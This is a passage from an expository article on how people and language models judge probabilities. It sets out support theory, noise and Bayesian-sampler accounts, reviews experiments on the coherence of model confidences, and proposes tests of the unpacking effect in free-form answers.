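With d = 0.1, a true proportion of 0.05 becomes 0.14 on average, and 0.95 becomes 0.86. Although a zero is as likely to be misread as a one, the errors push judgments towards the middle because a rare event has many more zeros than ones to misread.

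For n alternatives of which exactly one is true, the true proportions sum to 1, so the average judgments sum to

(1 − 2d) + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d.

The judged probabilities of two complements sum to 1, and each further alternative adds d to the sum. If the alternatives are instead the n parts of a broader claim, their sum exceeds the judged probability of the whole by (n − 1)d on average. The sum for the three natural causes of death exceeded the judgment of the whole by 15 percentage points, which would require a d of 0.075. The derivation does not involve forgotten cases or attention.

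Noise also produces the conjunction fallacy. Judgments of "A and B" and of A each vary around an average, so people will sometimes rate "A and B" as more probable than A by chance, most often when the true probabilities are close together. If both judgments are equally noisy, this can happen at most half the time. The 85% rate in the Linda problem is well above that limit, but Costello and Watts attribute such high rates to flaws in the original problems. They cite later experiments that used bets or added a third option, "A and not B", in which the rates were between 10% and 50%.

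Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a related account in 2020, the Bayesian sampler, in which the shift towards the middle is sensible. A person imagines or recalls N cases, S of which fit the claim. The raw proportion S/N is unreliable when N is small, since an explanation that happens to be missing from ten imagined cases is not impossible. The person therefore reports

(S + β) / (N + 2β),

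where β is a positive number that represents a prior expectation that probabilities are not extreme. Suppose β is 1 and four explanations for the port's decline appear in 5, 3, 2 and 0 of ten imagined cases. The judgments are 6/12, 4/12, 3/12 and 1/12, which sum to 1.17. On average, the formula gives the same result as misreading marks with d = β/(N + 2β), here 1/12. Larger samples would bring the sum closer to 1.

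Zhu and colleagues describe this as trading some coherence for accuracy. By the accuracy argument, however, some coherent set is more accurate than these four numbers in every possible case. The person goes wrong by treating each explanation as a yes-or-no question with a prior centred on 0.5. Someone who considered all four together could divide by N + 4β, which gives 6/14, 4/14, 3/14 and 1/14. These sum to 1 and still do not rule out the explanation that never came up.

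### Evidence that separates the accounts

Costello and Watts rely mainly on a test in which the noise should cancel. The addition law of probability requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

In the noise account, each of the four average judgments contains one d. Two of these are added and two are subtracted, so they cancel, and the average result should be 0 even if all four judgments are biased. In two experiments, people's judgments came very close to the values that probability theory requires for expressions in which noise cancels. Support theory does not predict this, because its rules do not restrict the support for "A and B" and "A or B" in this way.

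Costello and Watts also think the result counts against the view that people use rules of thumb, but this is less clear, because one such rule passes the test perfectly. Suppose people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with three-quarters of the weight on the lower, and "A or B" with three-quarters on the higher. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70 then give 0.40 for "A and B" and 0.60 for "A or B", and 0.30 + 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.60 = 0. Yet these people commit the conjunction fallacy, since 0.40 exceeds 0.30, and also judge "A or B" less probable than one of its parts, since 0.60 is below 0.70. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that this second error is very common and that the pattern of errors fits averaging.

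Several other results favour support theory over noise. With four alternatives, the noise account predicts a total of 1 + 2d whatever the evidence. In the experiment on students' majors, the total depended on the course, so noise could explain the result only if people misread their memories more often when thinking about statistics than about French literature. The Bayesian sampler could explain it only with smaller samples for the courses most closely related to the majors, which seems the opposite of what we should expect.

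The physicians' prognoses are also hard to reconcile with noise. An average judgment cannot be lower than d, so the 14% average for dying in hospital means d was at most 0.14. Four prognoses could then sum to at most 1.28, but the sum was 1.64, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 1.34. The same limit applies to the Bayesian sampler, whose average judgments have the same form. However, only about thirteen physicians judged each prognosis, so the 14% is uncertain.

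Neither sampling account predicts that two descriptions of one event will get different probabilities, unless the description also changes which cases people recall. Adding that assumption would bring in much of support theory's explanation for the hung jury example. It might also accommodate the horse and cirrhosis examples, which the original support theory cannot. Sampling and support may therefore describe different stages of one judgment. The wording would affect which cases come to mind, and noise or a cautious prior would affect how people turn those cases into a number.

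The noise account and the Bayesian sampler predict the same average judgments for simple claims, conjunctions and disjunctions, but not for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of snow given that it is cold. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler fitted the average judgments better. For the spread of individual answers, the better model depended on how large a sample people were assumed to use. In their simple forms, both accounts and support theory require the judged probabilities of complements to sum to exactly 1 on average, so sums below 1 are a problem for all three.

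## Whether language models show the same patterns

If support theory fits language models as well as people, it matters for long answers, which unpack their subject by opening with a general claim, naming rival explanations and adding detail to each. Experiments have found only some of the human patterns, and only in some models. No published study appears to have tested the unpacking effect itself in free-form answers.

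### Predictions for a long answer

Suppose a model judges each claim about the port without comparing it with the others. Support theory then predicts the following patterns, shown here with invented confidences:

| Prediction | Confidences in the answer | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rival explanations add up to more than 1 | Silting 0.70, plague 0.40, something else 0.20 | A total of 1 |
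| A catch-all gets too little | "Something else" 0.20, but later war 0.15, a rival port 0.12 and loss of the charter 0.08 | At least 0.35 for "something else" |
| A general claim gets less than a detailed version | "Trade with Flanders fell" 0.60, but "trade with Flanders fell because large ships could not enter the harbour" 0.68 | At least 0.68 for the general claim |
| Confidence in a conclusion rises after elaboration | Silting as main cause 0.70 at the start, 0.80 after three paragraphs about silt | Depends on what the paragraphs add |

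Neglecting unnamed alternatives would produce the first two patterns. A detailed claim can receive a higher confidence than a general one because the detail supplies a mechanism, which makes the event easier to imagine.

The theory's ratio formula shows how elaboration would change a judged probability. If silting has a support of 7 and everything else has 3, the judged probability of silting is 0.70. If three paragraphs about silt raise its support to 12, the judged probability rises to 12/15 = 0.80. If the paragraphs were about plague instead, and raised the support for everything else to 5, it would fall to 7/12 = 0.58. A rise can be justified if writing about the harbour brings up facts that the model had not used before, but greater length alone does not make silting more probable.

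Support theory and the noise account both predict that the probabilities given to a claim and its negation will add up to 1, and that those given to separately judged causes will add up to more than 1. Only the noise account predicts that replacing "something else" with "war, a rival port or something else" will change nothing on average.

### Early signs of a human pattern

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put 24 pairs of events to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. Half the pairs concerned the English weather and half concerned politics. The models judged each event alone and various combinations of the two, some with one event negated. The researchers then combined the judgments into expressions that equal 0 if the judgments are coherent, such as

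P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

If every judgment is shifted upward by the same amount, this expression comes out too high, but the shift cancels in balanced expressions such as the addition law. The models' results followed this pattern, as people's do, and the larger models came closer to coherence.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pattern comes from training models to predict the next word, which resembles the Bayesian sampler's use of a prior. The evidence for this is limited, because much simpler behaviour gives the same pattern. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the expression above and 0 on the balanced ones. These models varied their answers, but a general tendency to answer closer to 0.5 would be enough to explain the result, whatever caused it. If the pattern came from next-word training, later models should show it too.

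### Ten questions about three labels

The closest test of support theory so far is by Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the task was to classify a second sentence as definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the first. The other 60 gave passages from a medical study and asked whether they supported a yes, a no or neither. For every item, the researchers asked ten questions:

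- whether the label is X, for each of the three labels
- whether the label is not X, for each of the three
- whether the label is "either Y or Z", for each of the three pairs
- which label applies.

They put these questions to Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. For Qwen, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply. They also asked Qwen to state its probabilities in writing for the "X" and "not X" questions.

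| Average over the items | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z added up | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| "X" plus "not X" | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| "X" plus "Y or Z" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | |
| "Y or Z" minus "not X" | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 | |
| "Y or Z" minus the separate confidences in Y and Z | 0 | −0.14 | −0.04 | |

In 159 of the 160 items, Jev's confidences in the three labels added up to more than 1, as support theory predicts. Its confidences in "Y or Z" were also lower than the sum of its separate confidences in Y and Z, which the revised theory allows. But in 132 items, Qwen's first-word probabilities for the three labels added up to less than 1. Its stated probabilities added up to about 1 overall only because a low total for the sentence pairs (about 0.91) offset a high total for the medical questions (about 1.22).

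Neither Jev nor Qwen showed the unpacking effect. "Not X" and "either Y or Z" describe the same event, and the effect would give the longer wording a higher probability. Jev instead gave it a probability 0.05 lower than the shorter wording, and Qwen gave it one 0.06 lower.

This result is weaker evidence against support theory than it looks. Every question began with a paragraph that defined all three labels and explained that exactly one of them applied. A question about "not X" was therefore already partly unpacked, because the paragraph had named Y and Z. If unpacking works by reminding people of cases they had overlooked, there were no overlooked cases for it to add here. The effect could be much larger in an answer that mentions "other causes" without naming any.

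The full list of labels can explain why unpacking did not raise the confidences, but not why it lowered them. Sloman and colleagues found that listing untypical cases can lower people's judgments, apparently because the listed cases replace stronger ones. That explanation fits poorly here, because Y and Z were the only cases. The systems may handle "either … or" differently from "not". Li and colleagues used only one wording of each kind, so they could not separate an effect of unpacking from an effect of the wording.

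The results also depend on how researchers measure a model's confidence. Qwen's first-word probabilities favoured "no" so strongly that it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When the statement was that the second sentence definitely follows from the first, the average probability was 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for the negation. When Qwen stated its probabilities instead, it accepted both more often than it rejected both (47 pairs against 10). A finding that Qwen is or isn't subadditive would therefore need to specify the method.

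### Testing the noise account

For three alternatives, the noise account of Costello and Watts predicts that the confidences will total 1 + d on average, where d is the chance of misreading a memory. Jev's total of 1.141 therefore gives d = 0.141. The account then predicts that the confidences in "X" and "Y or Z" will add up to 1, and that the confidence in "Y or Z" will be 0.141 lower than the sum of the separate confidences in Y and Z. The observed total was 1.004, and the observed difference was 0.137.

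The fit is less impressive than it looks, because all three figures come from only two averages. Jev gave a single label 0.380 on average, which is 0.047 above the coherent value of 1/3, and gave "Y or Z" 0.624, which is 0.043 below 2/3. Once d is set to match the excess for single labels, the account passes the one real test left, since the shortfall for "Y or Z" is about the same size.

It fails on negations. "Not X" should have the same average as "Y or Z", about 0.62, but Jev gave it 0.674. As a result, "X" and "not X" added up to 1.054 on average (95% confidence interval 1.045 to 1.063). Both the noise account and support theory predict 1. Most of the excess came from the sentence pairs, where the average sum was about 1.07, compared with about 1.02 for the medical questions.

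Ordinary variation between replies is too small to explain the failure. Jev's answers to the same question differed by 0.012 on average. With that much variation, a coherent system's sum for a typical pair would be about 0.013 away from 1, but Jev's was 0.064 away.

Allowing different rates of misreading for the two questions does not rescue the account either. If the rates are d₁ for "X" and d₂ for "not X", and the true probability of X is P, the average sum is

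1 + (d₁ − d₂)(1 − 2P).

When P is 0.5, this equals 1 whatever the two rates are. But Jev's excess was largest near the middle, at 0.13 when its confidence in "X" was between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.01 when that confidence was close to 0 or 1.

The two wordings describe the same event but received different averages, so no account that uses only the event's probability can fit both. Jev may lean towards "yes" when it is uncertain, but a general lean should also have raised "Y or Z", which came out too low. Support theory correctly predicts that the description matters, but it predicts a difference in the opposite direction.

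Qwen's first-word probabilities for three alternatives total 0.71. Under the noise account, that total can never average less than 1, so the result rules out the account for this method. It is also evidence against the idea that every model trained on next-word prediction will reproduce the human pattern.

### When related questions are in view

A person who sees all the alternatives together can make the numbers add up. To test whether Jev would do the same, Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about an item in one request, shuffled and with labels that didn't reveal how they were related. The average miss for "X" and "not X" stayed at 0.064, and the individual answers changed no more than they did when the researchers repeated a request.

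When Jev is asked which label applies, its probabilities always add up to 1 because it returns them as one distribution. They differed from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels by an average of 0.09 per label, and rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to add up to 1 did not bring the two sets closer. So dividing the port's three confidences by 1.30 would not necessarily produce the confidences the model would have given if asked to choose among the causes.

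Jev does not write out its answers one after another, so a chatbot could behave differently. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who each gave 78 probabilities about the 2020 presidential election shortly before it took place, such as the chance that Biden would win Ohio, or that Biden would win Ohio and Trump would win Missouri. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each participant. The prompt included the participant's age, sex, education and home state, and the original instruction to answer intuitively.

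GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state differed from a total of 1 by 0.00004 on average, while people's differed by 0.25. The probabilities of the four possible results in a pair of states should also total 1, because the results form a partition. Here GPT-5 was off by 0.001 on average and people by 1.25. A total can't be more than 1 too low, so many people must have given totals above 2. Support theory predicts this excess, and GPT-5 showed almost none of it.

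However, GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when the model judged Trump's chances in Ohio after Biden's, it could still see its figure for Biden. It could have used subtraction to make the two figures add up perfectly. Imannezhad and colleagues did not vary the number of visible answers, and they argue that memory should matter little. Their experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 would have been as coherent if it had answered each question without seeing the others.

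Coherence was worse between simple and combined claims. GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy, rating "A and B" as more likely than one of its parts, in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. It also gave "A or B" a lower probability than one of its parts in 18.7% of cases, compared with 57.5% for people. GPT-5's error rates were even lower, at 12.9% and 14.7%, for a hypothetical 2028 election with unnamed candidates, so knowing the actual result does not seem to have kept them down.

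The two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated in people, but their correlation across the GPT-5 runs was 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues relate this to early models of judgment based on the mathematics of quantum theory. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 roughly obeyed the addition law, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), but got the conjunctions wrong. Suppose it gave A 0.80, B 0.50 and "A and B" 0.55. The addition law then gives "A or B" 0.75. The conjunction is 0.05 higher than B and the disjunction is 0.05 lower than A, so each error comes with an equal error of the other kind.

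### General claims and detailed versions

The human conjunction fallacy is strongest when the added detail suits a story, and conjunctions of election results have little story to them. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave Jev the original version of a well-known conjunction problem and an edited one. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original and wrongly in all 500 responses to the edited version, where it gave the correct option an average probability of less than 3%.

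Jev may have learned the answer to the famous problem without learning the rule, though Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim to show this. They then wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 15,000 responses, of which 54% were wrong. Jev was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. On two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

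These numbers are not directly comparable with the confidences in a long answer, because Jev had to divide 100% between two statements according to which was more probable. A low figure for "she has this job" therefore does not mean that Jev had low confidence that she has the job. Li and colleagues asked for separate confidences, and found that Jev gave a single label higher confidence than a broader claim containing it, by more than 0.05, in only 8.4% of comparisons. Their labels were abstract, so there was no story for an extra detail to fit. The two studies suggest that Jev's errors depend heavily on content and format.

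Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, used claims closer to those in an ordinary answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, generated historical, scientific and other claims whose truth was uncertain. The researchers removed near-duplicates and unsuitable claims, leaving 517. Each had a negation, a narrower version and a broader version, which they checked by hand. They used 400 of the claims to test six models, most small, and 100 to test GPT-4o.

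When asked directly for a probability, the models gave a lower probability to the narrower version of a claim than to the original in 58% of pairs on average, and a higher probability to the broader version in 72%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 66% and 74%. Asking the models to think step by step hardly changed the averages. The sum of the confidences in a claim and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.10 in 72% of pairs, and in 59% for GPT-4o.

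Some of the other 42% of narrower versions received the same confidence as the original. Freedman and Toni counted these ties as failures, reasoning that each change to a claim altered its probability. But a model that answers in round numbers will often give 70% to two slightly different claims, and equal confidences do not break the implication rule.

Another of their methods gives some idea of how much ties matter. It averages the five numbers the model was most likely to write, weighted by their probabilities, which gives finer values than the written number. With this method, GPT-4o's success rate on narrower claims rose from 66% to 76%, as we would expect if some failures were ties, although the method may also have helped in other ways. About a quarter of the pairs were still tied or in the wrong order, though GPT-4o is now well behind the best models.

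A claim can be narrower without containing an attractive detail. "The harbour silted up before 1380" is narrower than "the harbour silted up before 1400" but doesn't make a better story. To test support theory's explanation, researchers would have to compare details that fit the story with equally restrictive details that don't.

### Categories and their contents

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) reports a large-scale test similar to a comparison of packed and unpacked descriptions. Jev classified 2,500 short texts twice, once into broad categories and once into specific ones. The probability of a broad category should equal the sum of the probabilities of the specific ones inside it. Making the two sets of answers agree would require moving between 22% and 35% of the probability between broad categories, depending on the dataset. For Laya, an open model with about 421 million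 parameters, the figure was between 42% and 69%.

Unpacking could cause such a gap by shifting probability towards categories with many named members. It can't be the main reason in the dataset where Jev did worst, because each of that dataset's ten broad categories contained fifteen specific ones. An example from the same dataset suggests a more ordinary reason, which is that Jev's grouping of the categories differs from the dataset's. For a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev put all its probability on the specific category "pay bill", which the dataset places under banking. When asked for the broad category, its top choice was "utility", and it gave banking 0.

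The mistake came from an ambiguous name and can be explained without a general tendency to neglect unnamed cases. A long answer could easily have the same problem. A reader might count the loss of the port's charter under "politics" while the model counts it under "trade". The confidences would then look incoherent because the reader's interpretation of the claims differed from the model's.

### An experiment on unpacking in free-form answers

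A direct test would use several hundred questions, each with many possible answers and exactly one correct answer. The model would write a free-form answer to each question that discusses two possibilities and mentions others only in general terms. Researchers would then show the model the same text in fresh sessions and ask in each for its confidence in one version of the catch-all. No session would include another version or a list of the remaining possibilities.

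For the port, the versions and predictions might be:

| Main cause, apart from silting and plague | Support theory, compared with "something else" | Noise account |
|---|---|---|
| "War, a rival port or something else" | Higher | Same |
| "An earthquake, a fire or something else" | Same or higher | Same |
| "Some other cause, of whatever kind it may have been" | Same | Same |
| War, a rival port and any remaining cause, judged separately and added up | Higher | Higher |

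Coherence requires all of these to equal the confidence in "something else". The version with an earthquake and a fire tests whether unlikely examples lower the confidence, as they can in people. The long version without examples tests whether length alone changes it. Each version would need several paraphrases, so that a wording effect like the difference between "not" and "either … or" isn't mistaken for an effect of unpacking. Li and colleagues measured that difference to within about 0.007 with 160 items, so a few hundred questions should be enough to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

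Testing the effect of elaboration requires a different comparison, because a model may have good reason to change its mind as it writes. Researchers could choose at random whether the model writes three more paragraphs about silting or three about plague, then ask for its confidence that silting was the main cause. On any one question, the extra paragraphs could justify a change in either direction. But the random choice of topic is not evidence about what happened to the port, and a coherent reasoner cannot expect to become more confident in silting just by examining it. Over many such questions, average confidence in a given cause should be the same whether the model wrote more about that cause or about the alternative. Support theory predicts that it will be higher when the model wrote more about that cause.

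The researchers should also repeat the test with all the confidences in a single response, because readers would usually see them that way. Jhang (2026) made this kind of comparison for conjunctions in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, eliciting the numbers in separate calls in one condition and all together in the other.

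## How the way of asking changes coherence

A model's confidences in a set of claims are often more coherent when it gives them in a single response than when it gives them in separate sessions. In one experiment the difference was a few percentage points. In another, asking for all the confidences at once removed almost all the incoherence. The model may be reasoning about the claims together, or it may be choosing each number to match the ones it has already written.

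### One response or separate sessions

Jhang wrote short descriptions of 20 invented people, each with a statement A that suited the description and a less likely statement B. Models gave probabilities for A, for B, for both together and for at least one of them, either in four separate calls or in one response. One of the people, Tomasz, spends weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a list of birds. In a separate call, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It should therefore give at least a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck.

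For each person, Jhang subtracted the confidence in B from the confidence in "A and B". Coherence requires the result to be zero or negative. In all four model set-ups in the main test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting), the average result was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points lower when the model gave all four numbers in one response. The differences were statistically significant, but all were smaller than five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

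The average can fall without errors becoming less frequent. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini at the high setting, the average was already below zero with separate calls, which is coherent, and asking jointly lowered it further. Some people's numbers could have broken the rule just as often as before. Jhang gives the same warning, and adds that the joint request changed two things at once, by showing the model the related statements and by putting all the numbers in one call.

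Andrews and Sarkar tested all the laws of probability together. For each of 100 combinations of a share and a date, they gave each model the share's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next trading day. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise (large means at least one standard deviation). These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a small fall or a small rise". They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different user.

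Across 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Because arbitrage profit is also a distance, this means that GPT-OSS-120B's numbers could typically be made coherent without moving any of them by more than about 0.2 percentage points, while at least one of Mistral's had to move by about 20. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

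Even GPT-OSS-120B's small profit was too large to come from rounding. Rounding to four decimals could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, but the profit was at least 0.01 in six of the 100 cases. Random variation between replies explains little of the profit, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Averaging the five answers before testing them improved coherence only modestly.

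Andrews and Sarkar then put several questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one request:

| Questions in each request | Incoherence, compared with one question at a time |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement | Lower |
| Two events, neither of which contains the other | Higher |
| All 14 events | Almost zero, about what rounding would produce |

Adding a second question to the request does not by itself improve coherence, since the loosely related pairs made it worse. Coherence seems to improve only when the model can easily use the relation between the questions.

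With separate sessions, it was harder to give coherent probabilities for more closely related events. In one comparison, the researchers asked eight questions about two shares, four about share A alone and four about both shares. In some sets, the four joint events divided up a single event, such as "share A falls sharply", according to what share B did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that event. In other sets, the joint events were spread over different movements of share A, so no such sum applied. The average profit was about 0.001 higher in the first kind of set. A similar comparison across two days gave a difference of about 0.002. Both differences are small, but comparable to GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit in the basic test.

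### Irrelevant remarks and extra information

The rest of the prompt also affects coherence. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." At least six of the seven raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence significantly, in some cases about tenfold. The two largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A note saying that the person's phone battery was at 70% also raised incoherence.

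A slight pull towards 70% would be enough to cause a tenfold increase. Suppose a model's probabilities for the four ranges add up to 1, and the note moves each answer one-twentieth of the way towards 0.70. The four probabilities then add up to

0.95 × 1 + 4 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 1.09.

Dividing the excess of 0.09 by the four tickets gives an arbitrage profit of 0.0225 per ticket, about eleven times the model's usual figure. No single answer would look odd, since none would have moved by more than 0.035.

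The note about a gut feeling, unlike the phone battery or the coffee, could justify incoherent confidences. It suggests a 70% chance of a large fall in the session about a large fall, and a 70% chance of a large rise in the session about a large rise. A model that treats the hunch as evidence therefore has different evidence in each session, so its confidences need not be coherent across the two.

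Giving the model relevant information did not reliably reduce incoherence. Incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar added a count of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range. It rose sharply when they told the model to make that count itself, use the proportions as a starting point and then apply its judgment. This is possibly because the ready-made count gave every session the same coherent starting point, whereas the instructions left each session to count and adjust separately. Naming the company raised incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised it considerably. Each session may have interpreted the headline differently, making the answers diverge more. Andrews and Sarkar ran these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B and only on shares, so other models may react differently.

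### Stated confidences, sampled confidences and saturation

Separate confidences can also look coherent merely because they are saturated, meaning that they cluster near 0 or 1. A model that gives nearly everything a confidence of 1 will rarely break the implication rule, because two equal numbers cannot be in the wrong order.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses questions that take two steps to answer to demonstrate the problem. An invented example is "Where was the architect of the harbour wall born?" An easier version names the architect and asks only for the birthplace. A model can't be more likely to get both steps right than to get the second right when given the first, so its confidence should not be higher on the full question. The researchers tested this on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. They measured its confidence by asking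 it for a number, by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", and by sampling 16 answers and counting how many agreed.

| | Stated | True or False | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question received more confidence than the easier one | 4.9% | | 31.0% |
| Average departure from the product rule for the two steps | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Average departure from a total of 1 over rival answers | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |

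The stated confidences seem the most coherent in the first two rows because they are close to 1. Such confidences pass the implication rule because they are equal, and the product rule because 1 × 1 = 1, but they fail badly on a partition, as the last row shows. On a separate set of factual questions, the model often gave several competing answers to the same question, each with a confidence near 1, and these confidences typically added up to about 6. The sampled confidences pass the partition test automatically, since the shares of the 16 answers always add up to 1.

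Stated confidences are not always saturated. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidences separated right answers from wrong ones better than sampled confidences did. For this Qwen model, sampled confidences did better. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, it had the higher sampled confidence about 83% of the time, but the higher stated confidence only about 56% of the time, little better than chance.

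The 31% probably overstates how often the model's beliefs are incoherent. If the model gives an answer 70% of the time, the share measured from 16 samples will typically vary by about 0.11 from one batch to the next. When the two questions deserve similar confidence, that variation will often put them in the wrong order. Agreement between final answers also ignores how the model reached them. Suppose the model does not know which of several architects built the wall, but believes that nearly all of them came from Genoa. It may answer "Genoa" nine times out of ten. If it then learns that the architect was the one whose birthplace historians dispute, it may reasonably give that answer only half the time.

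The researchers attribute a violation either to incoherent beliefs or to sampled answers that do not represent the model's beliefs. Smaller tests of five other models gave violation rates between 14% and 40%, with wide margins of error. The comparison between methods is more reliable than any of these rates. A low violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the confidences vary enough to conflict.

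### Answers assembled from several components

A program may divide a long answer among several models or several calls to one model. Suppose one component covers the port's harbour and gives early silting a confidence of 0.80 and silting as the main cause 0.70. Another covers the remaining explanations and gives plague 0.40 and "something else" 0.20. Each component's confidences are coherent on their own, but when the program copies them into one answer, the confidences for the three causes add up to 1.30.

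Kotawala proved that, when each confidence in the final answer comes from exactly one component, coherent components guarantee a coherent answer if and only if the logical relations between components allow every combination of confidences that the relations within the components allow.

One half of the proof is easy to see when the components cover unrelated subjects. If one deals with the harbour and the other with the town's population, any state of the harbour can occur with any population. Each component's confidences come from some set of weights on its own possible cases, and multiplying the two sets gives a single probability distribution that produces all the confidences. For the other half, suppose that a relation between the components rules out some combination of confidences, as the rule about a single main cause rules out 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The components can still produce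 that combination, since each part of it is coherent. The whole may happen to be coherent, for example if the second component gives 0.20 to plague and 0.10 to something else, but it need not be.

Averaging avoids the problem if every component gives coherent confidences in all the claims, because the set of coherent confidences is convex and so their averages are coherent too. But with four components this takes four times as many judgments, so programs usually divide up the work instead.

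One of Kotawala's experiments divided the alternatives in each of 100 partitions among four models. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about its own alternative without seeing the others. None of the 100 resulting sets of estimates was coherent. In the worst set, about the largest AI stock market launch, the estimates were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50 instead of 1.

Disagreement between models caused only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the incoherence remained, depending on the type of relation. Stronger models also reduced it. For partitions drawn from a prediction market, a panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had an average Euclidean distance from coherence of 0.072, compared with 0.118 for the weaker panel, but some incoherence remained in 98% of the sets.

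Kotawala also tried several remedies that rely on the models themselves. The starting distances differ because the remedies were tested on different partitions and with somewhat different procedures, so only the two figures in each row are comparable:

| Remedy | Partitions | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each model web search results | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 |
| Show each model the list of alternatives | 100 | 0.235 | 0.090 |
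| Show the list, the rule that the total is 1 and the other models' numbers | 20 | 0.519 | 0.298 |
| Ask another model to reconcile the numbers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 |

Search results made 20 of the 30 partitions less coherent or left them unchanged. Support theory would predict this if each model found evidence mainly about its own alternative, because the evidence would strengthen that alternative and leave its rivals unchanged. Listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced the distance from coherence from 0.235 to 0.090. For a partition of four, that usually corresponds to reducing the error in the total from 0.47 to 0.18. A fuller prompt reduced the distance to 0.081, which was not a significant further improvement.

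Models still failed when they could see the rule and everyone else's numbers. Each could change only its own number, and all of them answered at the same time. In the worst example, the model that gave 0.73 would see three other numbers adding up to 1.77, so even an answer of 0 would leave the total far above 1. If all four models reasoned this way and answered 0, the total would be 0. They could succeed only if they all scaled their numbers down in the same way.

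One arrangement that Kotawala tested did work without projection. A frontier reasoning model queried the other models freely and then submitted all the numbers itself. No incoherence remained in 200 tests, but this arrangement used nearly seven calls for each alternative, while projection needs one.

### Reasoning across claims or fitting the numbers

The near-perfect result for 14 events has two possible explanations. GPT-OSS-120B may have considered the four ranges together and formed a better judgment of each, or it may have judged the first few events much as it would have separately and then used arithmetic to make the rest agree. Andrews and Sarkar cautiously favour the first explanation, and suggest that training could encourage such reasoning.

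The difference matters to a reader. Suppose the model would give the port's three causes 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 in separate sessions. These invented numbers show what it might write in a single response:

| | Silting | Plague | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits later numbers to earlier ones, silting first | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fits later numbers to earlier ones, silting last | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
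| Weighs all three before writing, in either order | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Every row is coherent. But if the model only makes the numbers fit together, its confidence in silting depends on where silting comes in the list, and the error ends up in the confidences for whichever claims come last.

Changing the order would therefore be a good test. If the model is fitting later numbers to earlier ones, the first number it writes should equal the one it gives in a separate session, and the later numbers should change. If it weighs the claims together, the first number should change as well and the order should matter little. However, a reasoning model can draft all its numbers before it writes any of them in the answer, so researchers would need to examine the draft or repeat the test with reasoning switched off.

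Another test could use the requests that paired each event with its complement. The 14 events make up seven such pairs, so one could calculate the arbitrage profit on just seven events, one from each pair. Their confidences should be more coherent than in separate sessions if thinking about the complement improved the model's judgment, but about as incoherent if the model merely subtracted its first number from 1.

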